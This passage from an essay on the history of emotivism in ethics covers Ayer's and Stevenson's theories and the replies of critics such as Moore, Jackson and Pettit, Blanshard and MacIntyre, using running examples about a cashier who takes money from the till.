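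Pigden then reverses Ayer's argument. He argues that we can be more certain that "good" can figure in true and false sentences than that the verification principle is correct, so if the two conflict, we should give up the principle. He concedes that Galileo's contemporaries could have used similar reasoning to dismiss the claim that the earth moves. But what people mean by their words depends partly on them, while the earth's motion does not, and Pigden finds it hard to believe that nearly everyone misunderstood "good" for centuries.

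This is a good reason not to derive emotivism from the verification principle. It is a weaker reason to reject emotivism itself, because people can use a word expertly without having a good theory of what it does. Pigden relies on a similar fact when he allows that a correct definition may not be obvious.

Ayer said in 1946 that emotivism would survive even if his positivism did not. The two are separable, since some other positivists defined moral words by the consequences of actions, which also satisfies the verification principle. Without the principle, however, Ayer has no proof that calling an act wrong states nothing. He can still argue that emotivism best explains some familiar facts, such as the tie between judging an act wrong and being moved to avoid it. He can also ask intuitionists how anyone could tell a correct intuition from a mistaken one. These are reasons to prefer emotivism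 to its rivals, but they do not rule the rivals out, which the original argument was meant to do.

### Expressing a feeling and asserting that one has it

Ayer's test rules out subjectivism, so he needs emotivism to be a different theory. He separates the two by distinguishing between expressing a feeling and asserting that one has it. He supports this distinction with the example of someone who shows boredom by tone or gesture alone.

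Jackson and Pettit (1998), in *A problem for expressivism*, reply that gestures and tones of voice are a poor guide to how words work. A yawn can express boredom by accident, but speakers must learn the word "wrong", and they use it on purpose. Jackson and Pettit draw on John Locke's seventeenth-century observation that people cannot agree to use a word for something without knowing what that thing is. For example, people could not agree to call a shape "Fred" if they were not allowed to find out which shape it was.

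If English speakers use "wrong" to express disapproval, they must be able to recognise disapproval in themselves and use the word when they believe that they disapprove. A sentence that people use by convention to convey a belief is true if that belief is true. When Ruth says "Taking that money was wrong", her sentence would then be true whenever she disapproved of the taking, and emotivism would turn into subjectivism.

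The obvious objection is that "Boo!" is also a conventional sign, yet nobody calls it true or false. Jackson and Pettit accept this but attribute it to the looseness of the convention. "But" suggests a contrast without stating one, and they think "Boo!" hints at dislike in a similarly loose way. Emotivists cannot say the same about moral words, which have to be precise enough for people to use them to discuss their attitudes. Orders are a harder case, because the convention for "Shut the door!" is as clear as any. Jackson and Pettit maintain that "Shut the door!" is true whenever the speaker is giving that order, which is hard to accept just to preserve the argument.

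Ridge (1999) gives the example of the question "Have you stopped smoking?" By a firm convention, anyone who asks it expresses the belief that the other person has smoked, but the question is neither true nor false. So a sentence can express a true belief without itself being true. Ridge allows that Ruth may express a belief about her own attitude when she calls the taking wrong. He denies that this is a moral belief, since she could believe that she disapproved of something and still wonder whether it was bad. Jackson and Pettit (1999), in *Reply to Ridge*, accuse him of holding incompatible claims, because a sentence that expresses a belief thereby reports whatever the belief is about. They do not discuss the question about smoking, which seems to be a counterexample to that claim.

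Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar suggested in 2003 that people might agree to use a word *when* they have an attitude without agreeing to use it *for* that attitude. In *Locke, expressivism, conditionals* (2003), Jackson and Pettit answer that agreeing on when to use a word can settle what it is used for. If a witness at a police line-up agrees to nod when she believes she is facing her attacker, everyone knows what the nod stands for.

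Schroeder (2010) gives the most general reply in *Does expressivism have subjectivist consequences?* He takes the central idea of expressivism to be that "Stealing is wrong" relates to disapproval of stealing exactly as "Grass is green" relates to the belief that grass is green. Any argument that "Stealing is wrong" reports the speaker's disapproval should therefore also imply that "Grass is green" reports the speaker's belief, which is absurd.

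Jackson and Pettit had pointed out that "Grass is green" reports *what* the speaker believes, while "wrong" has nothing similar to report. The aim of Ruth's disapproval is roughly that people not take money from tills, and she is not reporting that they don't. That difference is real, but Jackson and Pettit still need the premise that Ruth speaks because she *believes* that she disapproves. People normally say that grass is green because they believe it, not because they have noticed themselves believing it. Ruth can likewise call the taking wrong because she disapproves of it, without first forming a belief about her own state of mind. If so, her sentence need not report her disapproval. Ayer still has to explain the convention that ties "wrong" to disapproval, and his examples of tones and gestures do not explain it.

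### "Thrift is a virtue"

Ayer saw that Moore's argument from disagreement applied to him as well as to subjectivists. If one man says that thrift is a virtue and another says that it is a vice, on Ayer's theory neither states anything, so they cannot contradict each other. Moore thought it obvious that people dispute about value, but Ayer said that "one really never does dispute about questions of value", and that what look like such disputes are about facts.

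Ruth might tell Omar that the owner would have advanced the cashier's wages, or that suspicion fell on an innocent colleague. She would be correcting his view of the circumstances or the effects, hoping that once he knew the facts he would feel as she does. Ayer thinks such hopes usually come true, because people who argue with one another have mostly had the same moral education. If Omar accepts every fact and still approves of the taking, Ruth has no arguments left. She may tell him that his moral sense is distorted, but according to Ayer this is a form of abuse and means only that his values differ from hers.

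Argument can get further when people share a principle. If Ruth and Omar both condemn every breach of trust, they can investigate whether the taking was one. Ayer and a goal theorist describe such arguments in almost the same way, since both hold that whether an act violates given values is a question of fact. They differ over whether "wrong" *states* that fact. A goal theorist can say that Ruth's verdict is true relative to the values she and Omar share, while Ayer says that it expresses a feeling prompted by the fact.

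Ayer challenged doubters to invent an argument about value that does not come down to logic or empirical fact, and was confident that they would fail. He may be right, but he also needs the claim that people who have run out of arguments are no longer in dispute, and this does not follow. Jackson and Pettit mention two utilitarians, one who wants the greatest total happiness and one who wants the highest average. A policy might lead to a larger population in which each person is slightly less happy. The two could agree about all its effects, and about each other's attitudes, and would still seem to disagree about whether it was right.

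Most later philosophers who shared Ayer's general approach thought that he had conceded too much here. His account rules out the deepest disputes but allows factual ones, such as an argument between two abolitionists about the price of cotton. An abolitionist and a slave-owner who agreed about everything that slavery does to people would have nothing left to dispute, and it would make no sense to ask which of them was right. Jackson and Pettit note that Ayer is unusual among expressivists in denying moral disagreement, and that most others count a clash of moral attitudes as disagreement.

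Public reaction was sometimes harsher. In 1948 the philosopher C. E. M. Joad argued that Ayer's book had left readers with no basis for calling democratic conduct better than fascist conduct, and so had helped fascism spread. Ayer replied that the fascists were the ones who tried to infer values from supposed facts, which his theory rules out. Emotivism doesn't prevent anyone from condemning fascism. Joad's complaint has more force against Ayer's view that no argument could show such a condemnation to be correct.

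### The revisions of 1946 and 1949

In the 1946 introduction, Ayer softened his position on disputes. He now said that two people can disagree about a question of value without contradicting each other, as people do over matters of taste, and that each may sensibly try to change the other's attitude. He still thought that it made no sense to ask which attitude was true. By then Stevenson had built a theory on disagreement of this kind. But if a difference in attitude is enough for disagreement, Jackson and Pettit point out, subjectivists can appeal to it too, since subjectivists also think that Ruth and Omar have different attitudes. Emotivism then loses its advantage over subjectivism on this point.

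He also regretted having written as if people approved or disapproved of single actions. They usually disapprove of an action because they take it to be of a certain type, such as theft. Ayer concluded that someone who always disapproves of a certain type of action may call an action "wrong" simply to classify it as one of that type. A convinced utilitarian, for example, may call an action "right" and mean only that it is of a kind that promotes the general happiness, in which case he is making an ordinary factual statement.

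Ayer insisted that many other uses of moral words are purely normative, and that his theory was about those. But he had now accepted a goal-based account of what some speakers mean. Asking whether a sentence sounds self-contradictory will not show how many English speakers use "right" in this way.

Ayer returned to the subject in 1949 with *On the Analysis of Moral Judgements*. He opens by observing that philosophers have become more cautious and no longer call ethical statements meaningless, only different from scientific ones. When Ayer reprinted the essay in a collection five years later, a reviewer for The Spectator (1954) noticed that he no longer treated moral judgements as just expressions of emotion. Ayer now held that moral attitudes consist in patterns of behaviour, and that making moral judgements is part of the pattern. Disapproving of theft includes refraining from stealing,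 blaming thieves and calling theft wrong, and a person can do all this without feeling anything in particular at the time.

This version gives Ayer a better answer to Jackson and Pettit than his remarks about boredom did. If calling the taking wrong is part of Ruth's disapproval, she does not have to detect a feeling in herself before she speaks. But Ayer's doubts later returned. Moral sentences look very much like assertions, and in 1984 he suggested that Mackie's error theory, which holds that they are assertions and are all false, might be closer to the truth.

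## Stevenson's theory, 1937 to 1944

Ayer said little about how a word comes to express an attitude, and he denied that people ever really dispute about values. Charles Stevenson tried to do better on both points. He had studied at Cambridge, where he got to know Moore, Richards and Ludwig Wittgenstein, before working with Perry at Harvard. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Stevenson credits Ogden and Richards's short passage on ethics as the source of his ideas.

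Stevenson begins by asking what a definition of "good" ought to achieve. People who understand the definition should be able to say everything they want to say by using "good" in the defined sense, without ever needing to go back to the old, unclear one. A definition can pass this test even if it surprises people and doesn't sound like a synonym, so Stevenson avoids an assumption that caused trouble for Moore and Ayer. He grants that people sometimes use "good" to mean "desired by me" or "approved by most people", but asks whether they also use it in another sense that definitions of this kind miss.

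### Three requirements

According to Stevenson, common sense expects three things of the most important sense of "good".

- People must be able to disagree sensibly about whether something is good.
- Goodness must have "magnetism". Anyone who recognises that a thing is good must thereby acquire a stronger tendency to act in its favour.
- Scientific method alone must not be enough to show that a thing is good.

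Stevenson tests these on two definitions, "desired by me", which he attributes to Thomas Hobbes, and "approved by most people", which he attributes to Hume. In *Facts and Values*, a collection that reprints the paper, Stevenson (1963) admits that these attributions oversimplify Hume and perhaps Hobbes.

Hobbes's definition makes disagreement about what is good impossible. If one person says "This is good" and another says "That isn't so", the exchange becomes "I desire this" and "That isn't so, for I don't". The second speaker has simply confused the pronouns. Hume's definition allows disagreement, because two people can hold contradictory beliefs about what the majority approves of. But it lacks magnetism, since a person can see that most people approve of something without being more inclined to favour it. Perry's general definition has the same problem, as the case of the cashier's electricity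 showed.

Both definitions fail the requirement that science alone must not be able to settle what is good. Hobbes's would let a person prove that something is good by checking that they had not misread their own desires, and Hume's would let them prove it by taking a vote. Stevenson also considers a more careful definition: a thing is good if most people would approve of it once they knew its nature and consequences. This adds some research before the vote, but the vote still settles the matter. Stevenson calls the definition democratic propaganda in disguise. A democrat might accept the result, but an aristocrat could say that majority approval has nothing to do with goodness without seeming to misuse the word.

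The requirement about science is the easiest of the three to reject, because it comes close to simply denying what most goal theorists believe. Stevenson supports it with the example of the aristocrat and Moore's open question argument, so anyone who has an answer to Moore can reject it. Magnetism is a strong form of motivational internalism, so the amoralist is a problem for it. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevenson imagines a man who says he is convinced that what he did was wrong and is all the more in favour of doing it again for that reason. Stevenson thinks we would take him to be mocking conventional morality, not agreeing with us. That is plausible for a defiant man, but less so for one who agrees that his act was wrong and merely doesn't care.

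### The desert

Stevenson thought a kind of interest theory could meet all three requirements if it gave up one assumption. Earlier interest theorists had taken moral judgements to give information about what people desire or approve of. Stevenson allowed that moral judgements usually contain some information, but held that their main use is to change or strengthen people's interests. He compared the difference between the older theories and his own to the difference between describing a desert and irrigating it.

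Suppose you tell a man that he ought not to steal. He accepts that you and nearly everyone else disapprove of stealing, but he still doesn't disapprove of it himself. You will feel that you have failed to convince him that stealing is wrong. Stevenson's other example is a munitions maker who declares that war is good. If he meant only that he approved of war, people would believe him at once and he would have no reason to get excited. If he meant that most people approved of it, he would have to back down on learning that they didn't. Instead, he might insist harder, because he would have more minds to change.

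These examples count heavily against subjectivism but are less decisive against a goal-based account. The man might accept that stealing destroys the trust on which everyone's plans depend, and remain unmoved. Stevenson would say that he has still not been convinced that stealing is wrong, while a goal theorist could say that he has been convinced and doesn't care. Which description seems right depends on whether one already accepts magnetism.

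Stevenson also used influence to explain why moral attitudes are more alike within a community than between communities. One person says "This is good", another comes to approve and repeats it, and the judgement spreads. People who live far apart influence one another less. This explanation is plausible, but it favours emotivism only slightly, because a goal theorist can equally well say that neighbours come to share ends.

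### Emotive meaning as a disposition

Stevenson saw that Ruth can say "Taking that money was wrong" to influence Omar without influence being part of what "wrong" means. A man who tells a visiting neighbour "I am loaded down with work" may be giving him news, hinting that he should leave, or hoping for sympathy, but his words mean the same in each case. Stevenson calls the use of words to convey beliefs "descriptive" and their use to vent feelings, create moods or move people to act "dynamic". Dynamic use changes from one occasion to the next, so it cannot be meaning, and Stevenson needed something more stable that belongs to the word itself.

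In 1944 he answered that meaning is a disposition, and he explained this by comparing it to coffee's power to stimulate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A cup of coffee may wake one person up and barely affect another, depending on how tired they are, what they have eaten and how their nervous systems work. We still say that coffee's power to stimulate is constant. To describe this power fully, one would have to say how the effects vary with the amount drunk and the drinker's condition, and what in the coffee produces them.

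Similarly, a word has a fairly constant power although its effects vary. For a hearer, the word is the stimulus and a state of mind is the response, while for a speaker the state of mind is the stimulus and uttering the word is the response. The power is emotive meaning if the states of mind are attitudes, and descriptive meaning if they are beliefs or other thoughts about how things are. "Hooray!" has the same emotive meaning whether someone shouts it in great excitement at a football match or says it with hardly any feeling.

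Words acquire this power through repeated use in emotional situations, and they do not easily lose it. It would be hard to express merriment with "alas", for example. Stevenson also imagines a man in a group conversation who calls the 59-year-old Miss Jones an "old maid". He may mean only to describe her, but she will think he is encouraging the others to despise her. "Elderly spinster" would have given the same description with less offence. Emotive meaning therefore differs from a speaker's purpose, but it makes a word suitable for some purposes and not others. If Ruth wanted only to classify what the cashier did, "wrong" would be a bad choice.

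Stevenson's account explains how a word comes to have an emotive use better than Ogden and Richards had, but it does not show that moral sentences state no facts. The word "cancer" frightens people reliably enough to have emotive meaning on Stevenson's definition, yet "She has cancer" is true or false. Stevenson would have agreed, since he thought that almost all words have both emotive and descriptive meaning. He also described his comparison with coffee as half analysis and half analogy. To support emotivism about "wrong", he has to show that its emotive meaning is essential to moral judgement, unlike the emotive meaning of "cancer" in a diagnosis. He argues for this from what happens when people disagree.

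### "I approve of this; do so as well"

Stevenson thought nobody could define "good" exactly. A word with nearly the same emotive meaning, such as "desirable", would explain nothing, and a neutral phrase would leave the emotive meaning out. In 1937 he tried "We like this", said in the way a mother tells her children "We all like to be neat". She says it to make it true, and would not bother if she already believed it.

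*Ethics and Language* offers models instead of definitions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in detail. Stevenson's "First Pattern" takes "This is good" to mean "I approve of this; do so as well". Ruth's verdict then becomes "I disapprove of that; do so as well". The statement accounts for the link between her judgement and her own attitude, and the imperative accounts for her attempt to influence Omar. The pattern fits best when the speaker's attitude is the most prominent part of what she says.

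Stevenson pointed out several ways in which the imperative is misleading. It is too blunt, because nobody can approve of something just by trying. Moral words work more by suggestion, and they leave the hearer free to answer with a suggestion of his own. The imperative also makes Ruth sound as if she only wants to convert Omar, when she may be willing to change her own mind.

The statement that goes with the imperative is too narrow. Suppose Ruth condemns the taking because she thinks it damaged trust among the staff, and Omar defends it because he thinks it didn't. Their beliefs contradict each other, but the First Pattern covers only her disapproval and his approval, both of which are real. Stevenson later noticed another oddity. Under this pattern, Ruth could not fully justify her verdict without giving evidence that she disapproves, which nobody asks for in a moral argument. Stevenson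 withdrew the First Pattern in 1963, as Allan notes in *A Defence of Emotivism*.

### "This is X, Y and Z", with praise

On the "Second Pattern", "This is good" means "This is X, Y and Z", where the letters stand for qualities or relations. "Good" also has a laudatory emotive meaning, which lets the speaker express approval and tends to draw approval from the hearer. This pattern suits a speaker who has definite standards in mind. Ruth might mean that the taking betrayed a trust and cost the owner money, while also condemning it. Omar could then show that part of her claim was false, perhaps by proving that the owner had already written the money off.

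The letters can stand for facts about ends. If X is "defeated an interest that a more inclusive arrangement would have satisfied", the descriptive half of Ruth's verdict is Perry's complete analysis. Stevenson and a goal theorist could therefore agree about everything Ruth *stated* but still disagree about whether she had done anything else that was essential to calling the act wrong.

They would also disagree about whether English requires any particular X. Stevenson thought it doesn't, and that someone who condemns acts for being dishonourable uses "wrong" as properly as someone who condemns them for frustrating desires. In a 1950 essay summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that this is an advantage of his theory. If "good" meant "promotes survival", a person deciding whether an act was good would have to consider nothing but survival. He thought such a theory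 too restrictive, because people treat facts of every sort as relevant. Like Ayer's test, this argument counts against definitions that name a single fixed end, but has much less force against accounts like Finlay's.

Letting X vary raises the question of whether people with different standards still disagree. Ruth may call the taking wrong and mean that it damaged trust, while Omar may deny that it was wrong and mean that it left nobody in need. Both statements could be true, so on a goal-based account this looks like a misunderstanding. Stevenson replies that they still disagree even if their beliefs are compatible, because one is condemning the act and the other is refusing to. The emotive half of the pattern explains this disagreement, which goal theorists find hard to explain by other means.

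The Second Pattern has its own faults. It suggests that speakers have a precise list of qualities in mind, which they seldom do, and it mentions the emotive meaning of "good" without offering a phrase that has a similar effect. Stevenson also thought that ordinary English often has no rule to settle whether a quality is part of a moral word's meaning or something the word merely suggests. When Ruth calls the taking wrong, she may have *said* that it damaged trust, or she may only have led Omar to expect that she thinks so. If Stevenson is right, there will often be no definite answer to how much a sentence like hers describes, and neither he nor the goal theorist can say that it fits only their own account.

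### Persuasive definition

A speaker who defines a word may be doing more than explaining it. In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), Stevenson imagines a community in which "cultured" at first meant "widely read and acquainted with the arts". People came to admire these qualities and used the word in admiring tones until it became a compliment in itself. They then applied it loosely to anyone they admired for similar reasons, so its descriptive meaning grew vague.

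One member of this community cares little for reading and museums except as ways of developing imaginative sensitivity. He announces that "the real meaning of 'culture'" is imaginative sensitivity, although nobody has used the word in quite that sense before. The word will still be a compliment, but he wants people to apply it to different qualities. He is not reporting usage or introducing an abbreviation. If he succeeds, people will admire sensitivity more and mere reading less. Because the word is vague, his hearers may not notice that he has changed anything.

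Stevenson called this a persuasive definition, which gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while leaving its emotive meaning largely unchanged, in order to redirect people's attitudes. Such definitions often use "real" or "true", as in the claim that true courage is strength against public opinion. Nineteenth-century critics who said that Alexander Pope was not a poet were using a narrow definition of "poet" in the same way. Stevenson argued that the choice to accept their definition was not just about words, because accepting it meant denying Pope an honour. A scientist who introduces a technical term and doesn't mind what anyone calls the thing is not defining persuasively, even if the definition makes readers more interested in it.

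The idea applies to goal-based definitions that philosophers offer as proposals, as Perry did. Since "morally good" is a term of praise, someone who proposes that it mean "harmonises interests" is, on Stevenson's view, urging people to favour harmony. This explains why such definitions can provoke moral objections as well as linguistic ones. It does not refute the definitions. Stevenson did not think persuasive definitions were disreputable, and Perry gave reasons for his. But if Stevenson is right, a person who accepts the definition is taking a side on a moral question, not just learning what a word means.

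### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

Stevenson gave his clearest account of disagreement in *The Nature of Ethical Disagreement*, which he wrote in 1941 and published in 1948. Two people disagree in belief when they hold incompatible beliefs and neither is content to let the other's go unchallenged, as when doctors argue about the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something, the other disfavours it or favours it less, and neither is content to let the other's attitude stay as it is. By "attitude" he meant what Perry called "interest", and in 1937 he had spoken of disagreement in interest.

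In 1937 Stevenson gave an example in which one person says "Let's go to a cinema tonight" and the other says "I don't want to do that. Let's go to the symphony." Everyone would call this a disagreement, though neither has said anything the other thinks false. They can't both have their way, and each is trying to change what the other wants.

Disagreement in attitude is easy to confuse with disagreement *about* attitudes. If one person thinks most voters will favour a new tax and another thinks they won't, the two disagree in belief about the voters' attitudes, but both may dislike the tax. Stevenson remarks that people can likewise have opposed beliefs about head colds without having opposed head colds. He thought earlier interest theorists had overlooked this distinction. They could explain how people disagree about what someone desires or approves of, but not how desires and approvals can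 themselves be opposed.

Stevenson uses the distinction to reply to Moore's argument about sugar. He accepts that Ruth and Omar would not contradict each other if each reported only a feeling, but he denies that people must contradict each other to disagree. Someone who likes sugar and someone who dislikes it can accept the difference, but Ruth wants Omar to stop approving of what the cashier did.

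### The wage dispute

Stevenson uses a wage dispute to show how disagreement in attitude and disagreement in belief combine. A union representative says that a company ought to pay higher wages, and the company's representative says the workers ought to get no more than they do now. They disagree in attitude because the union is for the increase and the company is against it. They probably also disagree in belief about how much the cost of living has risen, how much the workers are suffering, and whether the company could pay more and still make a profit.

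Stevenson argues that the disagreement in attitude determines which facts are relevant to the argument. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will reply that this is true but irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anybody's attitude to wages now. Figures on the cost of living are relevant because they might change people's attitudes.

Disagreement in attitude also determines when the argument ends. If the company comes to support the increase while still disputing the union's figures, the union will stop arguing about the figures. If the two sides agree on every fact but remain opposed over the increase, neither will think they have settled anything. They may look for further facts, appeal to each other's emotions, go to arbitration or give up hope of a peaceful settlement.

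But a wage negotiation is an awkward example because it is partly a bargain. The company might agree to the increase only because a strike would cost more, and still think that the workers don't deserve it. The union would then stop negotiating, but the two sides would still disagree about what is right. Stevenson could answer that they still differ in moral attitude. He had said in 1937 that a person who morally approves of something, and doesn't merely like it, feels secure when it prospers and indignant or shocked when it does not. The company feels no indignation at low wages. On this answer, the moral disagreement continues after the negotiation ends, and Stevenson needs a clear account of which attitudes are moral, though he called his own description of them rough.

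### The public dole

Stevenson did not think that agreement about the facts would always end a moral dispute. In his example, two people argue about whether a public dole, a state payment to the unemployed, would be good. One is sympathetic by nature and the other is cold. Even if they find out everything the dole would lead to and agree about all of it, the sympathetic one may still call it good and the cold one may call it bad. They may also disagree because one is poor and out of work and the other is rich.

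Stevenson says that these two still disagree, because each opposes what the other favours, whereas Ayer would have said that they had nothing left to dispute. Stevenson agrees with Ayer that no rational method will settle the matter, but thinks the sympathetic person may settle it by describing the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the cold one begins to feel sympathy too. He sees no reason to scorn this method, since he thinks people's characters develop only through such contact with others.

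The example shows only that such a dispute is possible, and Stevenson declined to say how likely it was. He thought it useful for people to assume that shared knowledge would bring shared attitudes, because the assumption keeps them looking for mistakes in each other's beliefs, but he saw no evidence that it was true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yale denied him tenure after *Ethics and Language* appeared, apparently because he had said, as people were learning of the atrocities of the Second World War, that some moral disputes may have no rational solution.

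Goal theorists can also describe the dole case. They might say that the sympathetic person judges the dole by the needs of the poor and the cold one by some other end, so both are right, but then they must explain why the two go on arguing. They might instead say that "good" refers to everyone's interests. One of the two is then mistaken, even though both know all the consequences, because he has failed to see their overall effect on those interests. Stevenson's description is simpler than either, since it needs only the opposed attitudes, which everyone can see.

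### How reasons work

On Stevenson's theory, moral judgements are partly attempts to influence people, but people can still give reasons for them, as they do for imperatives. If two people disagree about whether to go to the cinema or a concert, one might mention that Greta Garbo is in the film, and the other might reply that Arturo Toscanini is conducting an evening of Beethoven. Each hopes that the fact will change what the other wants. Similarly, someone who says "Close the door" may add "We'll catch cold". This is a good reason for closing the door, but it isn't evidence that "Close the door" is true.

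Stevenson thought that facts support moral judgements in the same way. In 1944 he defined a reason as any statement about a matter of fact that a speaker thinks likely to alter attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways in which such a statement can work. It may contradict part of the judgement. If Ruth's verdict includes the claim that the cashier deceived the owner, Omar can answer it by showing that the owner knew. It may also change an attitude without contradicting any part of the judgement. If Omar learns that suspicion fell on an innocent colleague, he may stop approving of the taking, although he never believed that nobody would be suspected.

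Stevenson contrasts giving reasons with what he calls persuasion, the use of words' emotional force through metaphor, rhythm, repetition or tone of voice. If Ruth says that the taking was wrong and, when Omar asks why, says only that it was a violation of duty, she has repeated the condemnation without giving a reason. Stevenson thought that most arguments mix reasons and persuasion, and that reasons usually do more to bring people to agree. The emotional force of a moral word tends only to start the argument.

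Stevenson's definition of a reason is very broad. Richard Brandt soon objected that a fact can be likely to change someone's attitude without being relevant to the question. Stevenson replied that to call a reason irrelevant is to make a further moral judgement about what ought to influence people, and that he was only describing what does. This protects the definition, but he still needed to explain those further judgements, and he said little about them.

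People also weigh reasons when they are alone. Ruth may be unsure whether the taking was wrong. Part of her condemns the cashier and part of her sympathises, and Stevenson says that someone in her position is usually looking for facts that will bring her to one settled attitude. She is usually not trying to describe her present attitudes, although the First Pattern would seem to require only that she ask herself whether she disapproves. Stevenson later regretted writing so much about arguments between people and so little about this kind of uncertainty.

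Stevenson argues that this account meets his three requirements. People can disagree about what is good because their attitudes can be opposed. Goodness has magnetism because a speaker who calls a thing good favours it. Science alone cannot settle what is good, because people who agree about the facts may still have opposed attitudes. He also answers Moore's open question. Someone who asks whether a thing is good is asking for influence, and can sensibly do so however much they already know about the thing.

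Stevenson expected critics to say that people who ask what is good want to know a truth, not merely to be influenced. He replied that he did not understand what this truth was supposed to be about. His reply is a challenge to non-naturalists, but not an argument against them. He more or less admitted this in 1942, when he wrote that his analysis did not disprove the existence of a non-natural quality. Nor is the reply a challenge to goal theorists, who can say clearly what the truth is about.

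### Moore's reply of 1942

In *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore* (1942), a collection of essays edited by Paul Schilpp, Stevenson examined three of Moore's arguments against subjectivism. Moore replied in the same volume and conceded two important points.

One concerned Moore's old claim that subjectivism would make the same action both right and wrong. If "right" means "approved of by me, now" and "wrong" means "disapproved of by me, now", Omar can truly call the taking right and Ruth can truly call it wrong. But if Moore says "The taking was both right and wrong", by these definitions he is saying that he himself both approves and disapproves of it. Ruth's and Omar's feelings don't imply that. Stevenson traced the error to the hidden word "I", which refers to a different person each time the speaker changes. Moore agreed that he had made "a sheer mistake".

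The other point was disagreement. Moore said he had always known that two people disagree if one says "Let's play poker" and the other says "No; let's listen to a record". When he wrote *Ethics*, however, it had not occurred to him that moral disagreement might be merely of that kind. He now thought it might be, and that his argument from disagreement was therefore inconclusive. He was still somewhat inclined to think that people who disagree about right and wrong contradict each other. He thought the fact that they *seem* to was a reason, though not a decisive one, to believe that they do.

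In Schilpp's volume, Moore wrote that he was inclined to think that "right", "wrong", "ought" and "good" have only emotive meaning in their ethical uses, but also inclined to think that they do not. He added, "I do not know which way I am inclined most strongly". He later withdrew even this partial support for the emotive view.

Moore did not accept Stevenson's version of the theory, however. Stevenson held that someone who says "It was right of Brutus to stab Caesar" asserts that he approves of the stabbing. Moore thought that the speaker only implies it, just as a man who says "I went to the pictures last Tuesday" implies that he believes he went, since people usually believe what they say. The man's statement is about Tuesday, not about his beliefs. It would still be absurd for him to add "but I don't believe that I did", even though both halves of the sentence could be true. Moore thought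 that if any emotive theory was correct, it was more likely to be one on which the sentence about Brutus means just "Do approve of Brutus' stabbing of Caesar!" and describes nobody's attitude.

This is a good objection to the First Pattern, and it fits the fault Stevenson later found, that Ruth should not have to prove that she disapproves. It doesn't apply to the Second Pattern, whose descriptive half doesn't include the speaker's attitude.

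Moore also complained that Stevenson had only shown that the arguments against his view were weak, and had given no positive reason to believe it. This was a fair criticism of the essay Moore was answering. Stevenson's best positive argument used the example of the wage dispute, which he had already written up but would not publish for another six years. He argued that opposed attitudes explain which facts people treat as relevant and when they stop arguing. A philosopher who thinks the union and the company are contradicting each other needs another explanation for both.

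## Objections about feelings, reasons and mistakes, from 1939 on

While Moore hesitated over emotivism, other critics tried to refute it. In *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), W. D. Ross granted that people who call something good express an attitude towards it, but he insisted that they *mean* something about the thing itself. Many later objections develop this thought. People keep their moral judgements when their feelings fade, give reasons for them and suspect that they may be mistaken. All of this is easier to understand if the judgements are beliefs than if they are feelings.

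### The rabbit in the trap

In *The New Subjectivism in Ethics* (1949), Brand Blanshard imagines someone out walking who finds a rabbit that has died in a trap after a long struggle, and who remarks that its suffering was a bad thing. According to emotivists, "bad" expresses what the walker feels now. Blanshard infers that, on this theory, nothing bad happened until the walker came along, and that if nobody had found the rabbit, its suffering would not have been bad at all. In *Emotivism* he adds that animals tore one another apart for ages before there were people to disapprove, and nobody thinks their suffering became bad only when people learned of it.

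The philosopher Paul Edwards replied that no emotivist holds the view Blanshard attacks. Emotivists say that a person who calls suffering bad expresses an attitude, not that the attitude makes the suffering bad. Similarly, a man may start today to regret a quarrel he had ten years ago, but his regret doesn't change when the quarrel happened. The walker can be against suffering that nobody ever discovers, and she expresses this attitude if she says "It would have been bad even if I had never come this way."

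Blanshard answered that ordinary people want to know whether the suffering was bad independently of what anyone feels, and that emotivists have to say no. But emotivists only have to deny that its badness is a fact independent of feelings. They can still judge whether unseen suffering is bad, like anyone else. Blanshard shows that emotivists reject something many people believe about their moral verdicts, but not that emotivists must give up the verdicts.

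Another of Blanshard's examples is harder to answer. A ship's mate tells a passenger that the ship struck a whale in the night and that the whale died in agony. The passenger calls this a great evil, then learns that the mate invented the story. Blanshard says the passenger will now think he was wrong about the whale and also wrong to believe that something bad had happened. He also asks how an emotivist could explain the passenger's relief. Emotivists can explain the relief, because anyone who is against the suffering of whales will be glad that there was none. But they still need to explain how a verdict, and not only the belief behind it, can be mistaken.

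A goal-based account avoids Blanshard's objection if it counts the rabbit's own desires, since the trap frustrated those at the time. Even this would not have satisfied Blanshard, because he thought the badness lay in the suffering itself and not in the animal's aversion to it.

### When the feeling has gone

Suppose the walker repeats her remark a week later, when she is tired and feels almost nothing. Blanshard says she is making the same point as before. If her meaning has stayed the same while her feeling has nearly vanished, she cannot have been using the words mainly to express that feeling.

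This refutes the view that a moral judgement requires a feeling at the moment of speaking. It has little force against Stevenson, who took attitudes to be dispositions, or against Ayer, who in 1949 took them to be patterns of behaviour. A woman can love her brother while thinking about her tax return, and the walker can likewise remain opposed to such traps without feeling anything about them.

But the less an attitude resembles a felt emotion, the harder it is to say which attitude moral judgements express. The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made this objection in several works, including *After Virtue* (1981), as Mahon explains in *MacIntyre and the Emotivists*. People approve of wines and haircuts too, so if moral judgements express approval, emotivists need to say what kind. If they answer "moral approval", and moral approval is whatever moral judgements express, the explanation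 is circular. Ayer left the description of these feelings to psychologists. Stevenson mentioned indignation, but someone who is indignant, rather than merely annoyed, already seems to think that somebody has done wrong.

Emotivists therefore need to describe the attitude that moral judgements express without using moral notions. They might describe it by what it leads people to do, such as blaming others, apologising and expecting everyone else to join in. MacIntyre does not show that this is impossible, but he is right that the early emotivists had not done it. Fading feelings are not a problem for goal theorists, since beliefs survive changes of mood. But they too must say which desires or ends make a claim a *moral* one.

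### The amoralist

Suppose a third colleague, Nadia, agrees with Ruth that taking the money was wrong. She can explain why, she can predict what Ruth would say about other cases, and she isn't being ironic. But she feels no reluctance to steal from the till herself, and no guilt when she does. If Nadia sincerely judges that taking the money was wrong, then a person can make a moral judgement without disapproving of anything.

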